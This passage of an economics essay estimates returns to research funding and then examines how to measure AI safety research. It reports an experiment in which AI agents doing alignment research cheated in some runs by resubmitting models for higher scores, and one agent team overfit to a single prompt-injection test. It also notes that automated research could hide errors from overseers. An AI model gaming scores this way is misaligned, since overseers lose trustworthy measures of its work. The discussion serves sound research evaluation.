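Suppose p is 0.6, q is 0.5, and both links are 0.5. The left side is then 0.20 and the right side 0.25, so the two fields together pass the threshold although neither would alone. Burtsev gets the same result for companies that learn from one another's discoveries, copy tools and hire each other's staff. A study of one company can therefore find a weak loop even when the industry as a whole has a strong one.

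The network can also include money, but this requires five more elasticities. One of them is how much a given gain in capability adds to output, for which there is almost no direct evidence. These outer loops are also slower, because building a chip factory takes much longer than rewriting a program.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column in World Commerce Review, estimates that AI would need to automate only 13 percent of tasks to produce explosive growth. The column acknowledges that this assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks in the work that only people can do. With such bottlenecks, growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough.

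### Experiments and data that would settle it

The most useful experiment would measure m₂ directly. A company could randomly give teams either its newest model or an older one, then compare how quickly they complete the same kind of research work.

The gap between the models should be wide, because a wider gap requires fewer teams. Suppose the logarithm of a team's output has a standard deviation of 0.5, an invented figure. A comparison of models one point apart would then need nearly 900 teams in each group to distinguish an effect of 15 percent a point from one of 9 percent with the usual 80 percent power. With models five points apart, 35 teams in each group would be enough. The experiment should also account for the computing that teams use, because a team that finishes sooner by running twice as many experiments has not shown that the model made it more productive.

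Random allocation could also measure how well labour and computing substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams different amounts of labour and experimental computing. This is expensive with people, but AI labour is a cheaper stand-in. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If a manager answers 20, 25 and 80 percent, the gain from doubling both is much larger than the two separate gains combined, which suggests that labour and computing complement each other. Such answers would have the usual weakness of self-reports, though comparing a manager's own answers is less demanding than judging an overall speed-up.

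Companies could fill other gaps with bookkeeping alone. They know what they spend on researchers, experiments and inference, and how much computing has gone into each model since 2024, after which public estimates become unreliable. If they also tested new algorithms at several model sizes, outsiders could separate gains that survive without more computing from gains that depend on it. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the details could help other AI developers. Spending shares and a price index for research inputs would reveal much less about its methods than the evidence it removed, and they would replace the assumptions that now determine r.

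## Turning an estimate into the return on one more dollar

A funder can't tell from a precise value of r alone whether another dollar of research is worth buying. An elasticity compares two percentages, and one percent of a large budget costs more than one percent of a small one. Frontier Economics gives the example of UK manufacturers, which spend about 5.2 percent of their output on research. Across the studies it reviewed, a firm's output rises by about 0.07 percent when its research rises by 1 percent, which implies a return of 19 percent a year for these manufacturers. In an industry that spent half that share, the same elasticity would imply a return of about 38 percent, because the same gain in output would come from half the money.

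To convert an elasticity into money, a funder also needs the current price of research effort, the value of a higher knowledge stock, the effect of new results on later research, and a discount rate, which is the percentage a benefit loses in value for each year of waiting. In the field from the earlier examples, λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 and A grows by 20 percent a year. One percent more effort for one year raises A by 0.08 percent. If the field spends $10 million a year, the extra effort costs $100,000. If each 1 percent rise in A is worth $1 million a year to the people who use the results, the benefit is $80,000 a year at first.

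That benefit fades by 10 percent a year, as before. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of the benefit is 80,000 / (0.05 + 0.10), or about $533,000. Each dollar returns $5.33. If the field spent $1 billion a year and nothing else changed, each dollar would return 5 cents.

In general,

value of one dollar = (λ g_A × B / C) / (d − g_B + β g_A)

C is the cost of 1 percent of a year's effort, B is the yearly value of a 1 percent rise in A, g_B is the growth rate of B, and d is the discount rate. Old records can supply a usable λ or β, but C has to be measured at today's prices, because wages and the cost of computing may have changed a lot. B is often the hardest number to find, but it is simple for a whole economy, because a 1 percent rise in productivity is worth about 1 percent of output.

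### How much fading matters

With Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 for the United States, a gain in productivity fades by about 4.4 percent a year. The value of a 1 percent rise in productivity grows with output. If the discount rate exceeds output growth by 2 percentage points, a gain that starts at $1 a year is worth

1 / (0.02 + 0.044) ≈ $16

An analyst who ignored fading would divide by 0.02 alone and get $50. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps between the discount rate and output growth, and for the higher β that Erdil and colleagues estimated.

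| β | Gain fades by (percent a year) | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100 | $50 | $25 |
| 3.1 | 4.4 | $19 | $16 | $12 |
| 5.4 | 7.6 | $12 | $10 | $9 |

Economists disagree about the right discount rate. The choice strongly affects the estimated return on another dollar of research unless the benefits fade over time, in which case it matters much less because most of the benefit arrives early.

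The estimates of β are very uncertain, but the errors partly cancel. The estimate of 3.1 assumes λ is 1. If λ were 0.4, the same r of 0.32 would imply a β of about 1.25. The first year's gain would then be 60 percent smaller but last longer, so with a gap of 2 points its total value would be only about a third lower.

### Borrowing a year of research from the future

Tracking a gain forever requires assumptions about the distant future. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, calculated the return from only two years. In their calculation, the economy does a little more research this year and a little less next year, so that knowledge ends up where it would otherwise have been. The return is the extra consumption people get from the exchange.

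In a hypothetical economy, output grows by 3 percent a year and productivity, A, by 1.5 percent. The economy spends 3 percent of its output on research, and λ is 0.4. On a balanced growth path, β must then be 0.8.

1. People give up $100 of consumption this year and spend it on research, so the knowledge stock is slightly higher next year.
2. The extra knowledge raises next year's output. The gain is λ times productivity growth, divided by the research share of output: 0.4 × 1.5 / 3 = 20 percent, or $20.
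3. Next year, researchers don't need to produce the ideas that already exist. Producing them then would have cost $101.50, because the cost of a new idea rises by 1.5 percent a year, the difference between the growth rates of output and knowledge. People can consume that money instead.
4. The extra knowledge also makes next year's research slightly more productive, by (1 − β) g_A = 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 percent. Researchers can therefore cut spending by another 30 cents and still return knowledge to its old path.

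People gave up $100 and got back $121.80, a return of 21.8 percent. With s for the research share of output and g_Y for output growth, the formula is

return = λ g_A / s + (1 − β) g_A + (g_Y − g_A)

Jones and Williams compare this to buying an asset, collecting a dividend and selling the asset a year later. The first term is the dividend in extra output. The second is the effect on later research, which is negative if β is above 1. The third is the change in the resale price. Patents, taxes and monopolies don't appear in the formula. They affect the return only by changing how much an economy spends on research, and therefore s.

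#### Why ordinary estimates can be a lower bound

The usual estimate of the rate of return is the coefficient from a regression of productivity growth on research spending as a share of output. Jones and Williams show that this coefficient captures only the first term, the $20 in the example. It leaves out the effect on later research, which distinguishes research from ordinary investment, so the omission could be serious.

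But the two missing terms largely cancel. If existing knowledge makes research easier, new ideas become cheaper to produce, so the resale value of an idea bought last year falls by exactly the amount the idea contributed to research. This leaves (1 − λ) g_Y, or 1.8 percent in the example. When output is growing and λ is at most 1, this remainder lies between zero and the growth rate of output, so an ordinary estimate is slightly too low.

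Jones and Williams assume that the regression is unbiased, so their argument bounds only the error from the missing terms. If simultaneity has made the coefficient too high, adding a few percentage points for those terms makes the estimate worse.

The bound also depends on a balanced growth path. For a gain that society keeps forever, the return equals the first-year yield plus output growth minus the rate of fading. On a balanced path with λ at most 1, a gain never fades faster than output grows, so the return is at least the first-year yield. But in the American record, research effort grew faster than a constant share of output would allow. With fading of 4.4 percent and output growth of, say, 3 percent, the return is 1.4 points below the first-year yield.

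A difference of 1.4 points hardly matters when the yield is 30 percent, but fading still has a large effect on the benefit per dollar. At that yield, fading lowers the rate of return from 33 to about 29 percent. At a 5 percent discount rate, it lowers the present value of the benefit from $15 per dollar to less than $5. A high rate of return gives little weight to distant years, so a funder who sees only the rate will miss most of the effect.

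#### How much more research would be worth doing

In the formula, the output yield is inversely proportional to the research share. Jones and Williams used this to estimate how far the United States was from the best level of spending. They started with a yield of about 28 percent, the average in the industry studies they reviewed, and compared it with the stock market's 7 percent return over the previous century. Quadrupling the research share would bring the yield down from 28 percent to 7, so they concluded that the best share was about four times the actual one. In the published article, Jones and Williams (1998) gave a more cautious range of at least two to four times. Any bias in the starting yield would affect both estimates. The calculation is also about applied research by companies, so it provides little evidence about basic science.

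### The average return on all research

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, calculate the return without regressions by imagining that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of GDP. But every later improvement arrives a year late, so income per person is 1.8 percent lower in every future year than it would have been. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that loss has a present value of 1.8 / 0.05 = 36 percent of a year's GDP.

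With g for the growth of income per person and s for research spending as a share of GDP, the average benefit per dollar is

(g / d) / s = (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

Total research spending includes failed projects and duplicated work, and total growth includes spillovers between firms and the benefits of basic research, however long they took to appear. Case studies of successful inventions usually leave out the failures, while studies of firms leave out distant spillovers.

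Jones and Summers then changed the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Average benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.3 |
| Discount rate of 7 percent instead of 5 | $9.5 |
| Benefits begin after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits begin after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Subtract the growth that came from extra capital | $8.9 |
| Add the cost of private net investment | $5.3 |
| Add the cost of all extra capital per person | $4.0 |
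| Correct growth for inflation overstated by 1.1 points a year | $21.5 |
| Include the value of longer lives | $15.8 to $31.9 |
| Use figures for the OECD instead of the United States | $31.8 |

The largest downward correction comes from counting capital investment as a cost. A faster microprocessor is useful only once somebody has built it into a machine, so it is reasonable to count the machine as part of the cost. The upward corrections reflect benefits that American GDP leaves out, such as better health, or ideas that came from other countries.

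The calculation's weak point is its assumption that growth would stop without research. It credits research with all of the growth, so it can't be evidence that research causes growth. Jones and Summers acknowledge that workers improve some processes without formal investment, and suggest multiplying the result by the share of growth that depends on investment. If that share is one half, the lowest figure in the table falls from $4 to $2. Given this adjustment, their claim that a return below $4 is difficult to find seems too confident.

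### Why the next dollar earns less than the average dollar

Suppose a field spends $100 million a year and produces benefits worth $1 billion, an average of $10 per dollar. If λ is 0.4, spending another $1 million raises the year's progress by 0.4 percent, which is worth about $4 million. Duplication alone therefore reduces the return on an additional dollar from $10 to about $4.

Fading reduces the marginal return further but doesn't affect the average, because researchers who stop for a year take up the same problems when they resume.

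Jones and Summers provide a way to convert the average into a marginal return. In the notation used here, one multiplies the average by

λ / (1 + (λ + β − 1) g / d)

The λ in the numerator accounts for duplication, and the β in the denominator accounts for fading. The denominator also includes λ because better technology raises wages throughout the economy, including those of researchers. In Romer's case, λ = 1 and β = 0, so the factor is 1 and the next dollar earns as much as the average one.

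For other cases, Jones and Summers chose pairs of λ and β consistent with growth of 1.8 percent a year and a research workforce that grows by 2 percent, so every pair has an r of 0.9.

| λ | β | Marginal return as a share of the average | Benefit of one more dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.25 | 28% | $3.7 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 46% | $6.1 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 68% | $9.0 |
| 1.58 | 1.75 | 86% | $11.4 |

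The return on one more dollar can therefore differ by a factor of three even when the average and r are the same. The λ of about 0.4 from chess and the still lower average from the patent studies favor the first two rows.

Jones and Summers also offer a reason to expect the two returns to be close. People are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups were almost useless for predicting returns. If funders can't rank projects, the next one they fund should be about as good as those they already fund. This is a good answer to the worry that the best projects already have money, but not to the worry about duplication, because ten equally good teams can still make the same discovery.

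### Private and social returns

A company that pays for research wants to know its private return, the gain in its own output. A government or a foundation needs the social return, which also includes everyone else's gains and losses. Research in a government laboratory has no private return in this sense, because the laboratory sells nothing.

Frontier Economics puts the average private return at at least 14 percent a year and considers about 20 percent defensible. Individual estimates range from −55 to +231 percent. Jones and Summers, summarizing the review by Hall and colleagues, say the private return is likely 20 to 30 percent. Estimates of the social return are higher but vary much more, partly because studies count different beneficiaries.

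| Study | Beneficiaries counted | Return (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry studies in Jones and Williams | The industry that does the research | 17 to 34 |
| Some of the same studies | That industry and its customers in other industries | 71 to 107 |
| Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) | The firm alone | 21 |
| Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) | The firm, its competitors and firms with related technology | 55 |
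| Coe and Helpman (1995) | The whole country, for the G7 | 123 |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | American businesses, from nondefence government research | 140 to 210 |

Among the estimates for companies, the figures of 21 and 55 percent deserve the most weight because Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen used tax changes that altered the cost of research. Coe and Helpman's figure comes from a correlation between countries' research and their productivity, so simultaneity could have made it much too high.

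Converting the elasticity into a dollar return also magnifies small errors. Fieldhouse and Mertens' elasticity of 0.11 is for all government research capital. The nondefence half, which averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, has an elasticity of about 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives a yield of roughly 150 percent a year, and a change of only 0.01 in the elasticity would move that yield by about 26 percentage points. Fieldhouse and Mertens reported a range of 150 to 300 percent in the December 2023 version of their paper and 140 to 210 percent in the December 2025 version.

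For research by the British public sector, Frontier Economics found only one usable estimate, of about 20 percent. The gap between that figure and the American ones is far too large to be explained by differences between the two countries' scientists. Frontier Economics advises the British government to assume that the social return is twice the private one, or about 40 percent. This planning rule is cautious and leaves out benefits to health and the environment. It is sensible for a government that has to compare many projects without specific evidence on each, but it can't help a funder choose between fields because it gives the same answer for all of them.

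### When other funders respond

All of these returns are for a dollar that adds to research spending. If a foundation gives $1 million to a laboratory and another donor then withdraws $400,000, the laboratory has only $600,000 more. The effect on society also depends on what the other donor does with the $400,000. Suppose research in this field returns $5 per dollar and the donor moves the money to a cause that returns $2. Each dollar from the foundation then produces 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = $3.80. If the other cause also returned $5, society would lose nothing from the displacement, although the foundation would have had less influence on the laboratory than it thinks.

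The evidence suggests that when government funding rises, companies tend to add research money, not withdraw it. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research rose slightly after increases in nondefence funding and more after increases in defence research, though the larger rise later reversed. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes a study of OECD industries and French firms in which a 10 percent increase in government-funded research brought 4.3 percent more privately funded research. The effect in dollars again depends on the size of the budgets. One more government dollar brings in 86 cents of private money if companies in an industry spend twice as much on research as the government does, and about 22 cents if they spend half as much.

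These results may not carry over to foundations. A company can profit from building on a government laboratory's progress, whereas a donor who sees progress may conclude that the problem no longer needs help. A funder can often learn more by asking the other donors what they would do than by applying an average from defence spending.

### When researchers become more expensive

A large enough funder also raises the price of research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending is pay, and that the number of scientists hardly responds to pay in the short run. Part of any increase in government spending therefore goes into higher wages for existing researchers. He found significant wage increases in the United States, particularly in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting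 the pork barrel*, an article that discusses his results, reports that mining, civil and chemical engineers saw no such gains, which makes it less likely that a general rise in engineers' pay explains the pattern.

Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research spending may be 30 to 50 percent too high. A small rise in wages is enough to produce an error of this size, because every employer has to pay the higher wage. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, all of it on salaries, and a new funder adds $10 million. If wages rise by only 2.5 percent, the $110 million pays for 7.3 percent more researchers instead of 10 percent. An analyst who assumed the full 10 percent would overstate the effect on research effort by more than a third.

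The new funder may never notice, because it gets almost all the researchers it paid for, about 9.8 percent of the original workforce. The other employers, whose budgets haven't changed, lose about 2.4 percent of theirs. This is also displacement, but it happens through the labour market and can occur even when no other funder changes its plans. The higher pay is a transfer from funders to scientists, so it isn't wasted for society as a whole, but it buys no additional research.

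The study quoted by The National Interest found that the extra private research involved both additional hiring and higher labour costs. The two findings are compatible because a single industry or company can hire people away from others, while a whole country can add researchers only through immigration or training. A grant that is small relative to its field will also have little effect on wages, but suddenly doubling a small field's budget could raise them a great deal.

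Over a longer period, the supply of researchers can grow. Romer (2001) argues in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that spending programmes may have had little effect because policymakers neglected the training of researchers. A funder can avoid part of the wage effect by paying for doctorates several years before it expands its grants.

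## Measuring the inputs and outputs of AI safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or goals their developers did not intend. Estimating its return requires measures of effort and output over time. These are hard to build because people disagree about which work belongs in the field, and because more capable AI models often do better on safety tests even without any safety research.

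### What counts as safety research

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) count work as AI safety research only if its goals are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would qualify, but building a larger model that happens to make fewer mistakes would not. They argue that people often apply the "safety" label to anything a safety team publishes, and that companies and grant applicants have reasons to use it too broadly.

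This definition works well for output but not for a budget, because a funder can't know in advance what the research will find. A better measure of effort counts all work whose main stated purpose is to reduce harm from AI. Some of the money spent on this work will go to projects that fail or that only make models more capable, but it is still part of the cost.

A definition by purpose also leaves room for choice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a charitable funding platform, has three figures for its giving in 2025:

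- $324 million in public grants from its fund for AI
- $351 million by its own count of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training people
- $409 million in public grants if one adds its fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks.

The highest figure is 26 percent above the lowest for the same funder and year. The public list also changes over time. The 2025 total for the catastrophic risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because grants moved to other years or categories.

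### Money, people and computing

The table shows Manifund's estimates for philanthropic funders as of November 2026, in millions of dollars. The last row is the sum of the others.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
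| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The 3.3-fold rise in the total overstates the growth in effort. Many of the figures are best guesses, and several for 2026 are targets. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Some money may also appear in two rows when one funder gives through another.

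A single funder with a fixed definition gives a more reliable growth rate. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The expected rise from 2025 to 2026 is 2.8-fold. But commitments may run ahead of the work they fund, because grantees may spend the money over several years. If grantees spend half of each commitment in the year it is made and half in the next, spending rises 2.6-fold.

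Adding what research organisations receive to what funders give would count the same money twice. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's 2025 commitments came from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Individual programmes show only part of government spending. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that includes money from companies and charities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the contributors, but nobody has published how much each gave. In the United States, two federal agencies run AI Forge, which funds university research on controlling and understanding AI through awards of about $1.5 million each.

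Grant totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. To report that spending, companies would have to separate safety work from ordinary product development, which is difficult when the same training makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Some outside commitments are public. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and the data company Mercor has promised $5 million for safety research.

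Dividing spending by a wage again gives a rough number of researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, Coefficient's $351 million would pay for about 1,200 researchers for a year and $1 billion for about 3,300, or fewer if rapid growth in the field raises pay. The actual number could be quite different, since grants also cover computing, offices and events, and short contracts may pay more per hour than permanent jobs.

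Computing is better measured in chip-hours than dollars because its price keeps falling. Some safety research needs very little computing. Chen and colleagues' AI agents proposed 1,601 ways to train small models, each limited to about half an hour on one chip. Training a model in each way would take up to about 800 chip-hours, not counting the tests afterwards.

### Papers, ratings and adoption

The same experiment shows why a count of papers is becoming a poor measure of output. The agents wrote a short paper for each method, citing at least five earlier works. The project produced 1,601 papers and more than 8,000 citations, though its goal was one good method for each of ten problems.

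Expert ratings can cover work that no test measures, but their usefulness depends on what the experts rate. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which agents could train only methods that an AI judge found surprising. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In a separate audit, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy. Human experts might do better than the AI judge, but a more original method is clearly not always more effective.

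Funders already have ratings they could check against results. At grantmaking.ai, a programme within Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and 33 projects received money. Comparing the achievements of endorsed applicants who received grants with those of endorsed applicants who did not would help show what the money added.

Adoption by AI developers is stronger evidence that a result is useful, because adopting it takes time and money. But developers have more reason to adopt results that also improve their products, and they may adopt a safety test because it makes their models look good. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias test, BBQ, as a safety measure. BBQ's creators included that part only for comparison, and scores on it mostly follow general capability.

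### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models. This sum, which is a model's capability score, accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in the benchmark scores.

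Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. It measures how similarly the two scores rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable of any two models always scores as safer, and −1 means that it always scores as less safe.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
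| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
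| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table are no more distinct from capability than two ordinary capability tests are from each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are strongly correlated with capability and with the computing used in training. The results also depend on how a benchmark is scored. One common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 0.20.

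With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. A rough 95 percent interval is 0.63 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.82, and −0.06 to 0.64 for the correlation of 0.33. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low, but the data can't establish that Discrim-Eval's true correlation is below that threshold. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest because models from the same company resemble one another.

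A correlation also doesn't prove that capability causes the safety score. If companies put more safety work into their most capable models, capability and the safety score would rise together even if capability had no effect. This could explain part of the result for MT-Bench, but hardly any of the result for GPQA, which is a difficult science exam.

These correlations compare different models, so they don't rule out using a benchmark to test a safety method on one fixed model. Ren and colleagues think a rule requiring a fixed model would be too weak, because researchers have dropped such rules once a benchmark became popular. That is a fair worry about the field as a whole, but an analyst measuring one method can still keep the model fixed.

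For a series of scores covering several generations of models, the analyst should subtract the change that capability alone would predict. If a score rises by 10 points and the trend across models predicts a rise of 8, safety research explains at most 2 of the 10 points. On the sycophancy benchmark, the correction increases the estimated effect of safety research. If the trend predicts a fall of 5 points and the score doesn't change, researchers may have achieved a lot.

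Several of the same researchers later helped create MASK (2025), a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It tests whether a model's statements under pressure contradict its answers to neutral prompts, so an answer that is merely mistaken doesn't count as dishonest.

### Removing a specified failure

A more direct measure of output is how much of a known problem a method removes. Chen and colleagues use

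share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

On one test of whether a model invents facts, the starting score was 0.577 out of 1. Raising it to 0.80 would close 53 percent of the gap to a perfect score. A geometric mean combines the results from several benchmarks, and it is zero if the score on any one of them does not improve. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

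Using several benchmarks is essential because agents can learn to do well on one test without fixing the underlying problem. When a team of agents optimised for a single test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document mislead a model, it closed 71 percent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, the gap narrowed by 2 percent on one and widened by 12 percent on the other.

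### Why fewer incidents can mislead

The number of harmful incidents observed in practice can be a misleading measure of progress in AI safety, because it also depends on how much people use AI systems. It equals the number of uses, multiplied by the chance that a use goes wrong and the chance that somebody notices. Suppose people give a system 1 million tasks in a year, and one in 100,000 causes an incident that somebody notices, for a total of 10 incidents. If safety research halves that rate while use grows to 20 million tasks a year, the total rises to 100.

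The count of known incidents can also fall for bad reasons, such as weaker monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records of their agents' work, and none of it would have been counted if nobody had checked. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

Past incidents are an even weaker guide when people start to use models in new ways. An agent with access to a computer can delete a customer's files, for example, which a model that only answers questions can't do. Past records can also miss rare failures. A record of 10,000 tasks without an incident is still compatible with a rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 6,000 incidents in 20 million tasks.

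### How safety results feed later research

Chen and colleagues' project used earlier safety results in all three of the forms that feedback can take.

- **A method:** In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues published a way to reduce sycophancy with simple artificial training examples. Of the agents' proposals for sycophancy, 98 percent built on this approach.
- **An open-source tool:** Petri, which other researchers released in 2025, simulates conversations that tempt a model to misbehave. Chen and colleagues used it to check whether their results held outside the benchmarks.
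- **A trained researcher:** Chen did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which also supported the lead researcher of a similar project, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*. Chen had already co-written a paper on AI research in 2025, so the programme may not deserve all the credit.

Researchers can use the agents' papers and saved code to count the earlier results the agents drew on. Data on people are cruder. According to Manifund, the funder Halcyon Futures reports supporting 200 career changes, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact has made 1,276 grants. These figures don't show what the recipients produced afterwards or what they would have done without help.

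Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of how much access to earlier results helps. Agents given a prepared survey of the literature closed 29 percent of the sycophancy gap, compared with 21 percent for agents without it. Agents that could read one another's findings closed 23 percent, compared with 17 percent for those that couldn't. This is the right kind of experiment for measuring feedback, but each condition had only one run. Agents with full access closed 29 percent of the gap in one comparison and 23 percent in the other, a difference as large as the apparent benefit of sharing findings.

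### When AI systems do the safety research

In the main experiment, agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures, including deception, privacy violations and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model that showed the problem. They proposed methods, trained the model and received scores from a separate program. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

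Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals for seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. The best human proposal was much closer, since Anthropic puts the agents' lead over it at 20 percent.

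Chen and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so a proposal gets zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve, and a researcher who saw that result might have quickly fixed the problem.

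The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring method would appear about 8 points better than it was. The success on benchmarks the agents had not optimised for suggests that luck doesn't explain the whole result.

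The capability check was lenient too. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Some of the gain in safety may therefore have made the models less useful.

Thirty runs that started from a human proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups could read the same literature, however, so the test shows only that an extra human idea added little to what people had already published.

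#### What this says about tool feedback

The experiment shows that AI can do useful safety research when a computer can score the results quickly. It can't be used to estimate tool feedback, m, because that requires comparing weaker and stronger AI models, and all the main runs used the same model. Earlier Anthropic projects can't provide this comparison because they had different tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), for example, was about weaker models supervising stronger ones.

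The agents' abilities also came largely from general AI progress, so the experiment is mainly about how capability research contributes to safety research. Safety research feeds back into itself only to the extent that results such as Petri make later safety research easier.

The cost figures are encouraging but incomplete. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960 per failure. A single human proposal cost up to $1,200. The $960 excludes the chips, the agents that reviewed the literature and checked for cheating, and the people who designed the experiment and validated the benchmarks by hand. Those people may be the bottleneck, because the agents can't optimise against a failure until someone has learned to measure it.

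More AI labour could even make measured output less trustworthy for safety problems without a reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The research would then look successful and give developers false confidence in an unsafe model.

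It is also unclear how long the fixes last. In another test, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 percent. The agents had optimised for that audit, so their fix may do less well elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, or whether the same methods work on later generations of models. If each new model needs a new fix, the knowledge stock from this kind of research loses value quickly, even if finding each fix takes few resources.

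## Estimating the return to AI safety funding

Several people have modelled how much to spend on AI safety, when to spend it and on which programmes. Each had to assume how much harm an extra dollar prevents, which is the number a funder most needs.

### How much to spend

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of its income the United States should spend to make human extinction from AI less likely. In his model, people spend a share of GDP every year for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. With X for total spending, measured in years of GDP, the risk is

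δ(X) = (1 − φ) δ₀ + φ δ₀ e^(−kX)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and k measures how effective spending is. In his baseline, Jones sets δ₀ to 1 percent and φ to one half, and chooses k so that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. He values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy, and leaves out future generations.

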